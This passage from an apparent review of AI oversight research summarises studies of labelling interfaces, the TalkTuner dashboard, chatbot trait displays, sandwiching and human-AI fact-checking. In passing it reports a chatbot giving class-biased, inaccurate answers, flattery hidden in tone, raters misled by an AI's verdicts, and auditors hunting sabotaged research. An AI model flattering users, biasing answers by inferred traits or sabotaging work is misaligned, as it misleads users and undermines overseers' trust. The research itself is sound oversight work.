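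Ten people who use reinforcement learning at work then tried both interfaces, giving 21 minutes of feedback with each. They trained a one-legged robot to hop to the right, following a written rule about which movements were better so that the researchers could count mistakes. They supplied 86.7% more pairs with groups than with single comparisons, and 10.8% of the pairs were wrong, compared with 12.8% for single comparisons. The robot trained on group choices did better in seven of the ten sessions. If the interfaces were equally good, seven or more wins would occur 17% of the time, and Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

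This is promising for experts whose time is expensive, although several found the ring more demanding to use. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 movements per round and doubt that the design would scale to language models. Text is also slower to judge in groups, because a user can watch eight short clips at once but has to read eight essays one after another.

### Splitting answers into linked claims

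For text, *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) changes how the interface presents two answers. A language model splits every sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information, keeping the original words where possible. For example, a sentence about someone who "has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing them and one about directing them.

A second program scores each claim's relevance to the user's question from 0 to 1, and the display shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines labelled with a keyword connect similar claims in the two answers. Pointing at a claim highlights its counterparts and the original passage. The rater can also hide the claims and read the full answers.

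In the main experiment, 160 people each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. They chose the correct answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with the ordinary display, a gain of 4.7 points (*p* = 0.03). When the researchers left out ratings of complete certainty, 138 people remained and the gain was 6.4 points. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

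The experiment used only ten pairs of answers. The large number of participants makes the result fairly precise for those ten, but other pairs could give a different result. A follow-up with 36 people removed one feature at a time. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without the links and 63.0% without the grey shading. Participants made 108 judgements with each version, so the full version led to just one more correct answer than the version without links. Participants rated the full version most useful, but the follow-up can't show which feature improves accuracy.

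"Correct" here means the rater agreed with a published dataset of crowd workers' preferences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF brings people closer to the consensus view, which is a reasonable goal if developers want to know what most people find helpful. But if an answer was persuasive and wrong, the crowd may have preferred it, and a careful rater who noticed the error would be scored as wrong. An experiment on oversight needs a better standard, such as answers that specialists have checked.

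Shi and colleagues also say that DxHF is unsuitable for judging the coherence, tone or style of a whole text. One participant warned that a rater could analyse the claims without forming an overall impression. This matters for safety because flattery is often in the tone, and every claim in a bad argument can be true even though the conclusion doesn't follow. The language model that splits the text could also add bias, for example by dropping the "probably" from a cautious sentence.

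### Comparing DxHF with three ordinary labels

A developer who wants better labels could instead pay three people to use the ordinary display and take the majority choice. If each person is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The first term covers the case where all three are right, and the second covers the three ways exactly two can be right. With *p* = 0.616, the result is 0.234 + 0.437, or about 67.1%.

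| Method | Accuracy | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary label | 61.6% | *t* |
| One DxHF label | 66.3% | *t* + 18 seconds |
| Majority of three ordinary labels | 67.1% (calculated) | 3*t* |
| Majority of three DxHF labels | 73.6% (calculated) | 3*t* + 54 seconds |

Three ordinary labels are slightly more accurate than one DxHF label, but they are quicker only if each takes less than 9 seconds. Shi and colleagues excluded people who took less than 10 seconds per answer, so DxHF achieved nearly the same accuracy in less time. If an ordinary label takes a minute, three take 180 seconds and one DxHF label takes 78.

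Assuming that raters err independently overstates the benefit of voting, because a misleading answer tends to mislead several raters at once, and their votes then confirm the mistake. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which people judged whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about 5.5 ratings was right 80.6% of the time. Five independent raters would have reached about 90%, so voting delivered little more than a third of the expected gain.

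If the same fraction applied to DxHF's task, three ordinary labels would gain about two points instead of 5.5, and DxHF would be clearly better. This is only a rough estimate because the tasks differ. A more serious gap is that Shi and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the labels. Developers can also spend the same money on labels for new pairs, and nobody knows whether a few more points of accuracy per label would improve the chatbot more than a larger dataset would.

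### TalkTuner and what a chatbot assumes about its user

Raters influence a model before its release, while TalkTuner, a prototype, gave ordinary users some control during a conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024), which introduced TalkTuner, showed that a chatbot's activations contain information about the user's age, gender, education and social class, even if the user has mentioned none of them.

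The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The team had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the imaginary user had a known attribute, such as being over 64. They then added the words "I think the age of this user is" in the chatbot's voice, recorded the activations *x* at the last word, and trained a probe for each category:

probability = σ(*x* · *θ*),

where training sets the weights *θ* and the function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the best layer, the probes were right for 94% to 98% of the invented conversations they hadn't trained on.

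The dashboard displays these estimates beside the chat. The user can also pin an attribute, such as by setting gender to "male", and get a new answer. To produce it, the system adds a multiple of a second probe's weights to the activations, much as ConceptViz steers a model with a feature. To test this, Chen and colleagues generated answers to 30 questions per attribute at opposite settings, and GPT-4 matched the answers to the settings in 93% to 100% of cases. In one troubling case, with the user's class set to "low", the chatbot claimed there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had suggested some before.

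Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, its estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, lowered the class setting, and got an eight-day trip. Five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses, but participants were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chat.

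An incorrect label for a user could still accurately show how the chatbot represented them. One man saw that the system had classified him as a woman, and the chatbot was indeed recommending dresses. That classification explained the chatbot's behaviour better than his actual gender did.

The study was small, and most participants were highly educated. It also didn't compare the dashboard with an easier way to look for bias, which is to type "I am a man" or "I am a woman" and ask again. The dashboard saves typing and shows assumptions the user might not think to test, but it is unclear whether it helps people find more real biases.

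### Later displays of a chatbot's traits

Few researchers have followed TalkTuner in building tools for the public. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, November 2026) lists eleven interfaces to models' internals in a table, and only three are for lay users. One is TalkTuner, and a group at the MIT Media Lab made the other two. Those two show the chatbot's traits, such as empathy or sycophancy, instead of its assumptions about the user.

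In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot. About half of them saw a circular chart of traits predicted from the chatbot's activations. Those who saw the chart trusted their chatbots more than the others did (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7) and rated the chart as very helpful. But they revised their instructions no more often, ended up with chatbots similar to the other group's, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

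More trust without better understanding is a poor result for a safety tool, especially since some of the readings were weak. The researchers wrote instructions for five levels of each trait. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination, and a user could have relied on the hallucination reading as much as on the others. The evidence on trust is also modest, because the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups.

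The same three researchers tested a live version with 246 people, which they describe in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026). Before each reply, the system computes a score for each of six traits,

*s* = (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|²,

where *a* is the activation at the end of the user's message. The vector *v* is the difference between the average activations when the chatbot shows the trait and when it shows the opposite. The chart changes during the conversation, and a second panel plots how far a trait has drifted.

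After ten minutes of chat, participants rated the chatbot's traits, and the researchers compared these ratings with the scores that the chart displayed. People with the live chart came closest, followed by those with a fixed chart and then those with no chart. The charts also reduced overconfidence. But a participant could do well by remembering the chart and ignoring the conversation, so the experiment shows that ordinary people can read the display, not that they judge the chatbot's behaviour better.

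People without a chart may have described the replies correctly but been marked wrong because the scores from the activations differed. This is likely for sycophancy. In simulated conversations with the standard assistant, messages designed to provoke sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06, while messages designed to provoke empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66. Ratings of the conversations by independent judges would be a fairer standard. An even better test would use a chatbot with a planted tendency to flatter and measure whether the chart helps people notice it.

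### Sandwiching and human judges with AI help

Experiments on scalable oversight need a task that the human judge can't do well alone and someone else who knows the right answer. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a design called *sandwiching*, in which the AI is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The less skilled people try to get correct answers with the AI's help, without any help from the experts. Researchers then compare their answers with the experts' answers. In a first demonstration, people who could chat with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or unaided people.

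In a similarly structured fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether human judges could still add anything when an AI was more accurate. Crowd workers judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, with labels from high-quality raters serving as the correct answers. A separate AI that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, well above the crowd's majority vote.

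Their first improvement was to select which sentences people see, which is the sampling stage in Shi's model. The researchers ran the AI 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Using human judgements for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They chose the 0.62 cut-off because it worked well on the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

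Under this division of labour, no person would check roughly 125 of the AI's approximately 236 errors, because they were on sentences above the cut-off. This kind of filter misses errors that a model makes consistently, so people should also check some of the confident cases.

The second improvement concerned the display. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences.

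| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Raters who saw the AI's verdict followed it too readily. Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. A short form of debate, with one AI argument for each verdict, neither helped nor hurt. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy with evidence for the raters and a majority vote.

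Unlike the DiLLS experiment, this one had correct labels. Its results support the advice from the DECODE sessions to show evidence before conclusions, though these raters did best when they never saw the conclusion at all. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two more studies of people making judgments with an AI that is usually but not always right, and it was hard to give them useful help too.

The benefit didn't last when Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who were by then more practised. Their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant only once, on new raters, could therefore keep using it long after it has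 started to make them less accurate.

Fact-checking is also a fairly easy case for this kind of help, because a quotation from a web page can settle whether a sentence is accurate. The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study, who were looking for sabotaged research, had no such source and had to work out from the record alone whether an odd choice was a mistake, a shortcut or sabotage.
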